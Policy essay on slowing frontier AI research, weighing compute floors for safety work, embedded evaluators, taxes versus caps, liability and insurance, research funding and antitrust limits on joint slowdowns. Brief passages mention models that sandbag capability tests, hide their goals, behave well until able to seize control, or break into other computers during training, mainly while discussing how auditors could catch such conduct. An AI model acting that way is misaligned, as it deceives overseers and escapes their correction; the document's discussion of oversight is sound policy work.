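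An evaluator with access to computing records could subtract the compute used for customers from a company's total and compare the remainder with its reported research. A dishonest company could report research compute as customer use. felipecalerof thinks the cap on individual training runs would protect against this, because a huge run is harder to disguise than many small experiments. Regulators would also have to count related companies' compute together, or a developer could get a new allowance by creating a subsidiary.

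A developer could evade the limit by buying training data that a customer had generated with the developer's model. The AI Futures Project proposes forbidding developers to buy AI-generated data or train on data from customers, and protecting employees who report violations. Auditors would also have to look for models that deliberately do badly on capability tests. They could give a model extra training on AI research tasks to bring out hidden skills, and use other AI systems to search the company's records for signs of deception.

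The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would create a weaker version of embedded evaluation. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier with access to their full operations. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, each developer would choose its own verifier, which would report to the company and the Commerce Department every six months. Verifiers might therefore compete for business by being lenient. A 90-day waiting period could also begin and end between two reports, so a company could violate it before the next report was due. Evaluators who work inside the company every day would be more likely to notice the violation in time.

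Fist and colleagues would also put government staff inside companies. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, to have an annual budget of at least $84 million, and expect managing a response to automated AI research to take substantially more.

### Which work counts as safety research?

Any rule that requires or exempts safety research gives companies a reason to relabel capability research as safety research. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell the two apart, because most research will probably involve both and companies understand their own experiments better than outsiders do.

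Its answer is to make companies publish the results and most of the code from their required safety research. A company could still use that compute to improve capabilities, but it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Inspectors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, and would not need to classify every experiment.

Publication could make the research less useful, because a company might keep its best models and algorithms out of any experiment it had to publish. The AI Futures Project would therefore let companies withhold some details, such as code that reveals a model's design. It would also start with a floor of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities, and raise the floor to 25% if the arrangement worked.

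Waiting periods are harder to fix this way. If safety teams can use a new model immediately, a company may have them do capability work. If they must wait, they lose the best available assistant just when they need to understand the new model. The AI Futures Project would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if companies exploited them. Requiring companies to publish whatever the exempt teams produce could discourage abuse, though some security work would have to stay secret.

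### Would a speed limit serve the companies it restricts?

Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its advantage. The suspicion is reasonable when the head of a leading company asks for limits on the whole industry. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. But one morning's trading can't show whether investors expected the rules to help the company or thought the delay was small.

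The proposals would burden Anthropic. The government could block its internal training as well as its releases, and the rules would spare companies that aren't near the frontier. But a limit on every frontier company could still protect the leaders by holding back a challenger that was about to overtake them.

Companies might also capture their assessors. The AI Futures Project warns that developers will press assessors to find their models safe, and that it is hard to build an institution that can resist. A hostile government could abuse the same system by demanding harsh assessments of a company it disliked. Compute floors are less vulnerable to both problems because they apply the same percentages to everyone, and it is easier to prove that a company used too many chips for research than that an expert's estimate was biased.

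Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials can't block models through arbitrary or secret decisions. Fist and colleagues would reject any new regulatory system likely to be misused, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. These concerns favour starting with limits on compute, even though such limits track danger less closely than risk assessments do. The government could pilot risk assessments alongside the limits and make them binding only after the assessors had shown that they would contradict both the companies and the officials who appoint them.

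## Can taxes and liability make dangerous research less attractive?

Taxes and liability, unlike a speed limit, let a developer decide how much research to do, but make it pay for more of the harm its work does to others. The government collects a tax while the research is under way, whereas a court awards damages only after someone suffers harm. This difference matters most when the harm could cost more than the developer owns.

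### Taxes and caps

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou argued that taxes could correct markets in which prices leave out harm to third parties. A Pigouvian tax on each unit of a company's activity equals the harm that unit does to other people. The company then stops when one more unit would be worth less to it than the harm.

In an example with invented numbers, a developer uses q units of compute for research. One more unit is worth 100 − q to the developer if its research is going slowly, and 140 − q if it is going well. The developer knows which is true, but the regulator thinks the two are equally likely.

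If every unit does 60 of harm to other people, the right tax is 60 a unit. The developer then stops when another unit is worth 60 to it, which happens at 40 units when research is slow and 80 when it is going well. A regulator who sets a cap has to choose one number for both cases. The best cap is 60 units, which is 20 too many when research is slow and 20 too few when it is going well. The gap between value and harm averages 10 over those 20 units, so the cap loses 200 in either case.

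A cap becomes the better tool if research is harmless up to 60 units and every further unit does 500 of harm, because a cap of 60 units is then right whether research is going well or slowly. Under a tax of 60, a developer whose research is going well uses 80 units, and the extra 20 do 10,000 of harm in return for research worth 1,400. A tax of 80 would prevent this, but a developer whose research is slow would then use only 20 units and lose research worth 2,400.

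Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out the general rule. The advantage of a tax over a cap is approximately

Δ = σ² × (C″ + B″) / (2C″²)

σ² measures the regulator's uncertainty about the cost of restricting the activity. C″ is how steeply the cost of each further unit of restriction rises, and B″, which is zero or negative, is how steeply the benefit of each further unit falls. In the first example, σ² is 400, C″ is 1 and B″ is 0, so Δ is 200, the same amount the cap lost. If the benefit falls more steeply than the cost rises, Δ is negative and a cap is better. Weitzman gives the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights might attract too few, so it is better to order that number to fly.

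felipecalerof would use caps against catastrophic misuse and loss of control, where harm may jump at some level of capability, and taxes against harms that grow more smoothly, such as unemployment. Nobody knows where such a jump would come, but this doesn't remove the case for a cap. If the regulator in the second example knew only that the danger began somewhere between 0 and 120 units, the expected harm of another unit would rise by about 4.2 with each unit used. That is still four times as fast as its value falls.

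Taxes also work badly if research is most valuable when it is most dangerous. Suppose each unit causes 80 in harm when research is going well and 40 when it is slow. The right amount is then 60 units in both cases, so the cap loses nothing, while a tax of 60 loses 200. Frontier AI may well be like this, since a model that speeds up research makes compute more valuable to its developer and the next model more dangerous.

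A tax works better than a limit on quantity when a restriction covers many different companies, because a single price leaves most of the activity to those that value it most. Weitzman finds that this benefit disappears if the companies' costs rise and fall together, which is plausible for a handful of frontier developers using similar methods. The company willing to pay most for research compute may also be the most dangerous one. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, adds that quantity limits outperform even the best tax when regulators are severely uncertain about how steeply costs rise. Hill studies carbon emissions, but regulators know even less about the cost of restricting AI research.

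### Which activity should the government tax?

Many proposals to tax AI aim to raise revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, support a token tax because they worry that governments will lose revenue as AI replaces workers. Sellers would collect this surcharge from customers on the units of text that a model processes. One advantage of a token tax is that a country can collect it where people use AI, even if the chips are abroad.

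A token tax is poorly suited to slowing dangerous research. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that it doesn't apply to the training of new models. It could even make research relatively more attractive, because a developer would pay the tax on compute used to serve customers but not on compute used to train the next model. However, lower sales would leave less money for research, so the net effect is uncertain.

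| Tax on | What becomes more expensive | Main weakness as a way to slow dangerous research |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens sold | All paid use of AI | Misses training and internal use |
| Deployment, at a rate that rises with capability | Paid use of the most capable models | Misses internal use; customers can switch to open-weight models |
| Large training runs | Building a single large model | Misses most experiments |
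| Research compute | Experiments and training runs | Developers can label research as inference |
| Data-centre electricity | All computing | Also hits hospitals and universities |
| Unusually high profits | Commercial success | Misses research that has not yet paid off |

A tax on research compute comes closest to targeting dangerous research directly. If it applied only to purchases of computing time, large developers could avoid it by building their own data centres, so it would have to cover a company's use of its own chips too. It would also reward developers for getting more out of each chip. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which discusses taxes on electricity, emissions and FLOP, treats this effect as a benefit because its goal is more efficient AI, but the effect would be a drawback for a government trying to delay dangerous capabilities.

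To slow research for long, a tax on research compute would have to be high and keep rising. If a tax doubled the price of compute and a developer kept its budget the same, it could buy half as much. On Gan's assumption that research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, the developer would slow down by 29%. But if it could still afford to double its compute every six months, it would be back at its original speed after six months. felipecalerof sees some benefit in the tax's effect fading, because this releases part of the overhang gradually, but it also makes a fixed tax a poor way to slow research over the long term.

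Faivre and Cen think catastrophic risk is especially hard to price because both its probability and its size are speculative. They suggest a tax on excess profits may suit the risks of large models better. Such a tax would take money from the companies that gain most, but it would charge a careful developer and a reckless one the same if they earned the same profits.

Even a tax too small to change anyone's research could pay for inspectors. Congress gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at most $10 million for the 2026 financial year, far below the $84 million minimum that Fist and colleagues recommend. A 1% levy on what Anthropic alone spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 would have raised almost $100 million. Tax bills are also easier to pass, because a procedure called budget reconciliation lets the Senate approve them by a simple majority. The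 money would reach the inspectors only if the law reserved it for them.

### More expensive compute in a race

A tax on compute may change how much competing developers spend on safety as well as how much research they do. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance, p, and safety, s:

p = B × Xₚ^β

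s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Xₚ and Xₛ are the amounts of compute a developer uses for performance and safety, and A and B measure how productively it uses them. Its chance of winning the race equals its share of total performance, and its odds of avoiding a disaster are s to 1. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, while θ measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance rises.

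When the developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose a developer responds to the price by halving both kinds of compute, which multiplies s by 2^(θβ − α). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, an 80% chance of avoiding disaster rises to 85%. If θ is 0.5 instead, it falls to 77%.

A compute tax therefore makes this race safer if more capable models are much harder to control. It makes the race more dangerous if it mainly deprives safety research of compute, in which case exempting that research might help. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameters, but did not prove them mathematically. The model also does not include time, so it leaves out anything people might learn during a delay.

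Compute prices could differ between developers. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large discount for one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. A modest discount can make a disaster more likely.

Charging developers for the risk they create may not stop a race, because each still wants to win. In the two-lab game, a lab that goes fast gains 20 or 22 and adds 8 or 10 to its rival's expected loss from a catastrophe. With a tax equal to that added loss, both labs would still race.

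The same problem arises in Gan's model of three labs. Even if each lab had to count the losses of all three, it would accept a month's delay only if that reduced the hazard by about 11 times as much as the common rule requires. The government could set a higher tax to offset the prize for winning. Both models also leave out harm to the public, which would justify a higher tax anyway. Fudenberg and Koh also find that companies can sustain mutual restraint more easily if they bear some of society's losses.

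### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue whoever caused it. Under negligence, a victim must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays even if it was careful. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples of activities subject to strict liability, and argues that the law should treat frontier AI development the same way.

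The choice between negligence and strict liability affects how much research a developer does. Suppose a developer takes every reasonable precaution, and its next training run still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion of harm. Under negligence, its expected liability is zero, so the remaining risk gives it no reason to cancel the run. Under strict liability, its expected liability is $10 million, and it will cancel the run if the run is worth less than that. Strict liability also means victims don't have to show what reasonable care would have been, which is difficult when experts disagree about how to make a model safe.

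American liability law comes mostly from the states. Besides negligence, it includes product liability, under which a company pays for harm from a defective product. Whether an AI system counts as a product is still disputed. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue. California's SB 53 does not give victims of an AI disaster any new claim to damages.

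The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must show a defect, harm and a causal link, but they don't have to prove negligence. A court can presume a likely defect or causal link if the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Individuals can claim for injuries, damaged property and lost data, but companies can't claim for harm to their business. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims about AI easier to prove.

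### Harm that a company cannot pay for

A company can't pay more in damages than its assets and insurance allow, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this limit affects accidents. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but a developer worth $100 billion can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. A precaution that cost $2 billion and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the developer only $500 million in expected damages.

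In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay part of the cost of a possible disaster in advance through punitive damages, which courts award on top of a victim's compensation. If a model caused a smaller harm that the developer could pay for, the court would add a charge for the disaster the developer had risked.

Suppose a developer's conduct carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected harm of $100 million. It also carries a 10% chance of an accident that does $10 million of damage. If the developer would owe $1 billion in punitive damages after such an accident, and could afford to pay them, its expected payment for the risk of disaster would be $100 million, equal to the expected harm.

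Current American law would not allow this. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies the law's two main shortcomings as the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages. Some of those limits are constitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court suggested that few punitive awards much above nine times the victim's compensation would be lawful, and the ratio in the example is 100 to 1. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from punishing a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. A new statute might not get around these rulings.

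Weil acknowledges that the plan can deter only disasters associated with smaller, more likely incidents. A model that behaved well until it was able to seize control would give nobody a reason to sue beforehand. Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing accidents without making a disaster any less likely. Weil therefore wants the size of the damages to depend heavily on how closely the risk of the smaller incident is linked to the risk of a disaster. But a court would then have to estimate both that link and the chance of a disaster, and a Pigouvian tax is so hard to set because it requires the second estimate too.

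Compulsory insurance would increase the money available to compensate victims. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a summary of a talk by Weil, describes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer that could lose billions of dollars has good reason to inspect developers' safeguards and to charge lower premiums to developers with better ones.

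Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can see how careful a company is. If they can't, it weakens the incentive to be careful, because a careless company pays the same premium as a careful one. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could give insurers much of this information. Shavell also warns that such requirements may shut out companies with few assets, even when their work is worth the risk.

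Insurers also exclude risks they don't want to cover. Ordinary policies commonly leave out war and nuclear accidents, and since January 2026 American insurers have been able to add standard wording that excludes harm from generative AI. A law requiring insurance would therefore have to list the harms a policy must cover. No insurer could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, though, so the largest risks would remain partly uncovered.

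Despite these limits, Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil's argument is persuasive for accidents that a developer can pay for. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung have the stronger case for a pandemic or a loss of control, because the threat of a lawsuit is weakest for harms that large.

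### What lawsuits did to medical implants

Liability can slow a whole field, as it did with medical implants in the United States in the 1990s. Large chemical companies such as DuPont supplied the polymers for many implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with these devices, and patients sued DuPont, which could still pay. Suppliers then began to withdraw from the implant market, including from products unrelated to the lawsuits.

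Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the effect of liability risk on invention. Using 46,645 medical device patents filed from 1985 to 1995 in 2,696 technical categories, they compared the categories dominated by implants with the others, before and after 1990. They excluded jaw and breast implants because publicity about failures could have directly reduced demand for those products.

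The two groups followed similar trends until 1990. After that, each implant category produced an average of 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected from the comparison group's trend, a drop of 36%.

Several tests suggest that the suppliers' withdrawal was responsible. Patenting by American companies fell relative to patenting by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. At most 17% of the effect came from companies that moved their research from implants to other devices. Polymer patenting did not fall significantly, even at DuPont, because implants made up little of the suppliers' sales. The version published in 2022 also reports a large effect on implants and none on polymers.

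In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants. Patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit from greater safety.

Higher liability can also encourage research. Two earlier studies that Galasso and Luo discuss found that higher liability was associated with more research spending or more patents on average, perhaps because companies looked for safer designs. Galasso and Luo's later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, finds that lawsuits reduce new products only in the affected category of devices and appear to make devices safer. The threat of lawsuits is therefore more selective when it falls on the company that can redesign the product.

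In AI, a cloud company could find itself in DuPont's position. If courts held it responsible for its customers' models, it might refuse to serve small developers that an accident would bankrupt, while frontier developers with their own data centres could carry on. A law meant to slow frontier research would work better if it put liability on the developer and protected suppliers that had no part in building the model, much as Congress did in 1998.

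### Research that never reaches a customer

If a developer trains a dangerous model, uses it only for its own research and happens to hurt nobody, there is no victim who could sue, however large the risk was. The European directive also exempts a manufacturer that has not put its product on the market or into service. Lawyers could dispute whether a model used only inside the company qualifies for this exemption.

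Internal research can still harm outsiders, for example if a model breaks into another company's computers during training. Strict liability for dangerous activities suits such cases better than product liability because it doesn't require a sale. Someone who blasts rock has to pay for a neighbour's broken windows under the same rule. Weil's framework likewise covers training as well as deployment.

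Liability for harm after a model's release can also discourage the research that precedes it, because investors fund training in the hope of selling the result. But this effect is weak for automated AI research. A developer can profit from a model by using it to build the next one, and keeping it internal reduces the chance of a lawsuit. Liability for customers' injuries could therefore encourage developers to keep their most capable models for internal use.

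A tax on research compute avoids this problem because the developer owes it even if the model never leaves the company. An insurance requirement could do the same if it applied before training began. The insurer would then have to price the risk of a model that did not yet exist, much as a licensing agency would have to assess it. If no insurer offered a policy, the requirement would in effect ban the training run, and the insurers would not have to justify their refusal in court.

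## Can funding move research from dangerous capabilities to protection?

A tax on research compute makes dangerous work more expensive but doesn't fund work on protection. Governments, charities and companies can fund that work directly. However, researchers don't move easily between subjects, and more money for one subject doesn't always reduce work on another.

### What steers invention

Economists use the term "directed technical change" for the way incentives push invention toward one technology and away from another. Inventors work on what they expect to sell. They also build on what they already know, so a company with a thousand engine patents finds another engine easier to design than its first battery. Companies also have to hire from the existing pool of researchers, most of whom trained in whatever was popular at the time. A temporary subsidy may have lasting effects because the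 knowledge and trained people remain after it ends.

*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tested this idea on the car industry. It counted patents from 3,412 companies and individual inventors between 1986 and 2005, separating "clean" patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles from "dirty" patents for combustion engines. Fuel prices rose at different times in different countries, mainly because of taxes, and each company depended on some countries more than others. The paper estimated that dependence from where each company had sought patents before 1986.

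A 10% higher fuel price was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. The effect on clean patents wasn't statistically significant under one alternative method, though Aghion and colleagues doubt that the method suits their data. Doubling a company's stock of dirty patents was associated with 47% more new dirty patents but only 10% more clean ones, while doubling its stock of clean patents was associated with 24% more new clean ones. Companies also did more clean work if their inventors lived in countries where other firms were doing it.

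This momentum fades. If knowledge loses 20% of its value a year, as Aghion and colleagues assume, their estimates imply that a one-off boost to one company's clean knowledge would lose half its effect in about five years, or in about eight if every company got the same boost.

Public research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean or dirty patents. They were associated with more "grey" patents, which cover ways to make combustion engines burn less fuel, and most of the subsidies were for energy efficiency. The subsidies may therefore have achieved their purpose without moving companies to a new technology.

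Clean cars also have buyers. In a later study of 8,562 firms, Aghion and co-authors found that exposure to stronger environmental attitudes made firms more likely to invent clean technology, especially in competitive markets. Pandemic protection has few such buyers, so someone else has to fund it.

### The price of changing subject

Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, studied grant competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set aside $2–3 million at a time for narrow topics such as brain tumours in children. Myers compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

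Myers also used scientists' choices of which competitions to enter to infer how much money it took to attract them to less familiar subjects. A scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. According to an American Economic Association summary, similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the size of the fund. But targeted grants also seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost (Myers 2020, *The Elasticity of Science*).

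At $4 million each, $100 million would move 25 scientists that far. AI researchers may be cheaper to move because safety and capability research use many of the same skills, but a funder may have to compete with frontier developers' salaries.

These results favour recruiting people whose work is already close to the subject, and paying for the move. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let scientists change the focus of their laboratories. Longer funding might help too. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) offered academics hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms. Longer and larger grants made them less concerned with speed, which suggests that many scientists race because they are competing for money. Longer grants also made researchers more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure.

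### Paying for work that nobody buys

A better way to detect deception in AI models would help everyone a deceptive model might harm, but none of them has much reason to pay for it alone. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, suggest that such work may be easier to encourage outside the private sector.

Grants suit questions whose answers nobody can describe in advance, such as how to tell whether a model is hiding its goals, because the funder pays for the attempt and accepts that it may fail. A public laboratory is better for work that needs secrecy or continuity, such as testing whether models can help design biological weapons. Its permanent staff can keep working on a subject after a typical grant would have ended.

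A prize pays only for success, so the funder must be able to recognise it. In 2025, the US defence research agency DARPA awarded $4 million to the winners of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software. Prizes suit this work because the flaws are easy to check and many of the people who maintain this free software couldn't pay for the repairs. A prize for "solving alignment" would be much harder to judge.

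An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In 2009, donors promised $1.5 billion to raise the price manufacturers would receive for supplying pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. A similar promise could work for cheap pathogen detectors or better masks, which people need in large numbers, but not for a discovery about how neural networks represent goals, because there would be no units to buy.

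Governments can also attach conditions to things they buy anyway. For example, an agency could buy AI models only from developers that allow outside testing. This creates demand for safety work without using the research budget, but a developer will refuse if the condition costs more than the contract is worth.

Tax credits are poorly suited to work that earns nothing. After a 20% credit, a $10 million project with no revenue still loses $8 million. Credits are more useful for protective work that companies almost find worthwhile, such as securing their own models' weights. A credit can also discourage the work it excludes. If all other research earns a 20% credit, each dollar spent on excluded capability research costs a company the full dollar instead of 80 cents, which is 25% more.

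Free compute suits researchers who have ideas but can't afford to test them on large models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the testing group METR takes no payment for its work but receives model access and usage credits from AI companies. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A company could withdraw this support after a harsh report, so evaluators would be more independent if a public body supplied the compute.

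### How much do governments and companies spend?

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that frontier companies disclose how they allocate compute. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic's total computing bill from July to September was almost $10 billion, including the cost of serving customers. If the July week was typical, safety compute cost less than about $600 million over those three months.

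Staff sorted that week's work into categories as best they could, so the 6% is a rough estimate. It may also understate the effort put into safety. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports the company's caveat that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. Counting publications could overstate safety's share because, as a commenter on *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* points out, frontier developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable.

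Gan cites two much higher targets. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years. That amount was fixed, so its share would have shrunk as OpenAI's total compute grew, and OpenAI dissolved the team responsible the following year. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

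Government programmes dedicated to AI safety are small by comparison. Funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation was capped at $10 million for 2026, enough to pay for about two hours of Anthropic's computing that summer. The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million for grants combined with access to compute. Governments spend far more on cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness, but those budgets rarely show how much is for threats from AI.

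### Who should give up the compute?

If a frontier developer does more safety research, it has fewer chips for something else. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks whether the chips should come from customers or from capability research. The equations for capability, safety knowledge and hazard are similar to those in his model of risk ceilings. Here he adds the value of services to customers, which is proportional to

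√(model quality × compute serving customers)

The last chip is therefore worth half as much to customers as the average one. A regulator tries to make catastrophe as unlikely as possible while delaying no milestone by more than 12 months and limiting customers' losses to 11.5% of the value they would have received during the 18 months of full-speed development.

| Policy | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Risk of catastrophe |
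|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers give up compute throughout | 50% | 15% | 35% | 58% |
| Customers give up compute early | 50% | 26%, then 5% | 24%, then 45% | 52% |
| Capability research gives up compute throughout | 41% | 14% | 45% | 55% |

The last policy is worthwhile only if customers can't use a large share of the chips that become free when development ends. Taking a unit of compute from capability research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because safety researchers get more time before each new capability arrives. But it also delays better models and the date when the developer can give its research chips to customers. If customers could then use almost all the chips, the delay hurts them more than giving up some compute now. If they could use less than about 64% of the total, capability research should give up some compute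 as well.

As in Gan's model of risk ceilings, early safety research does more good. Customers also lose less from it, because models are still weak. Under the third policy, safety research returns to its usual 5% after 30% of the capability gains have been made.

The answer also depends on the share of compute that capability research already uses. If that share is above 64%, cutting capability research is cheaper even if customers could use every freed chip. According to its accounts, Anthropic spent at least 73% of its compute budget in the first half of 2026 on something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from capability research. However, the 73% includes free users, internal use and safety research, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

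Gan again starts from the AI Futures Project's 75% risk. He considers only one developer and assumes the danger ends when development stops. If the danger present at that point instead persists and fades only as safety knowledge grows, devoting 14.5% of compute to safety still leaves a 99% risk.

### When safety research makes models more capable

Some safety research also improves AI products. Safety researchers helped develop training on human feedback, which also made chatbots useful enough to sell. "Grey" car patents, which cover more efficient combustion engines, pose a similar problem. These engines emit less per mile, but they also make combustion cars cheaper to run, so people may buy more of them.

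How serious this is depends on how separable safety research is from capabilities research. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* describes the view that researchers can make significant advances in safety with theory or older models. Funders who believe this can pay for safety research without paying for stronger models. Bryan and Teodoridis are less optimistic. In 2024, they saw growing evidence that more complex models may be easier to align and interpret, so limiting model size could block research that would make models safer.

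Safety research can be worth funding even when it speeds up capabilities. In one variant of Gan's model, part of the benefit of safety compute spills over into capability research. Raising safety's share to 14.5% still lowers the risk from 75% to about 59%, close to the 58% without a spillover. Funders can also favour work that adds little to a model's abilities, such as screening DNA orders.

### When new money leaves dangerous research alone

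Suppose 90 researchers work on capabilities and 10 on safety. A grant that brings in 10 newcomers doubles the number working on safety but leaves capability research unchanged. If 10 capability researchers switch instead, safety research still doubles and capability research loses a ninth of its staff. In the car study, higher fuel prices reduced dirty patents but subsidies didn't, which suggests that a subsidy for protection works better alongside a tax on dangerous research.

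Protection is worth having even if dangerous research does not slow down. A funder who also wants to reduce dangerous research can refuse to pay for specified work, as the United States did when it withdrew federal money from much embryonic stem cell research. But if the restriction covers only the grant money, the recipient can pay for the excluded work with other funds.

A stricter condition would forbid dangerous research anywhere in the organisation. A university department might accept this if it depended on the grant. A frontier developer would be very unlikely to stop training its best models for a few million dollars, so such conditions are better at keeping universities out of dangerous research than at slowing the companies that lead it.

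### When funders back the wrong technology

Funders can also misjudge which technology is protective. Bryan and Teodoridis give the example of nuclear power in the 1950s, when engineers were studying dozens of reactor designs. By 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission accepted applications only for "proven reactor concepts", and safety rules favoured the same designs. Light-water reactors came to dominate the industry, although experts at the time didn't consider them the most promising for efficiency or safety. Engineers are only now returning to alternatives such as molten salt reactors.

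The same could happen in AI if funders put most of their money into one alignment method and trained a generation of researchers in it. Prizes and purchase commitments reduce this danger because they let the inventor choose the method, but they work only when the funder can define the result. For earlier-stage research, a funder can support several competing approaches and review them at fixed dates, far enough apart that researchers don't go back to chasing quick results.

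## May competing companies agree to slow down together?

A frontier developer that slows down alone risks losing ground to its rivals. They could avoid this by agreeing to slow down together, but agreeing to improve their products more slowly would be a way of competing less, and competition law (called antitrust law in the US) exists largely to stop rivals from making such agreements.

A court can't tell a safety agreement from a cartel by asking whether the companies profit from it. Companies can earn more by fixing prices than by competing, and in the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, labs can also earn more by holding back together than by racing.

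### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American law from 1890, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are automatically illegal, even if the companies can show that the agreement did some good.

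Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by letting them build a product that none of them could build alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would bring the same benefit.

It isn't clear which test courts would apply to a joint slowdown. A plaintiff would compare it to an agreement to limit output, which is automatically illegal. The companies would reply that courts rarely condemn an unfamiliar kind of agreement without studying its effects. Executives can go to prison for up to ten years, though prosecutors normally reserve criminal charges for automatically illegal agreements. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses under either test.

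Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and it lists limits on "technical development" as an example. An agreement is exempt if it meets four conditions. It must improve production or distribution, or promote technical or economic progress. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, every restriction must be indispensable, and enough competition must remain. The companies must prove that their agreement meets these conditions, and the European Commission can fine them up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they fail.

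Regulators have used both laws against carmakers that held back technology. In 1969, the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled that year. In 2021, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. They had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology. Daimler paid no fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission didn't object to other parts of the cooperation, such as agreeing on a standard filler neck for the cleaning-fluid tank.

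Unlike the carmakers, who delayed a protective technology, AI developers would be delaying a dangerous one. This difference matters only if a court will weigh safety against competition.

### Safety as a defence

The US Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a justification for restricting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work.

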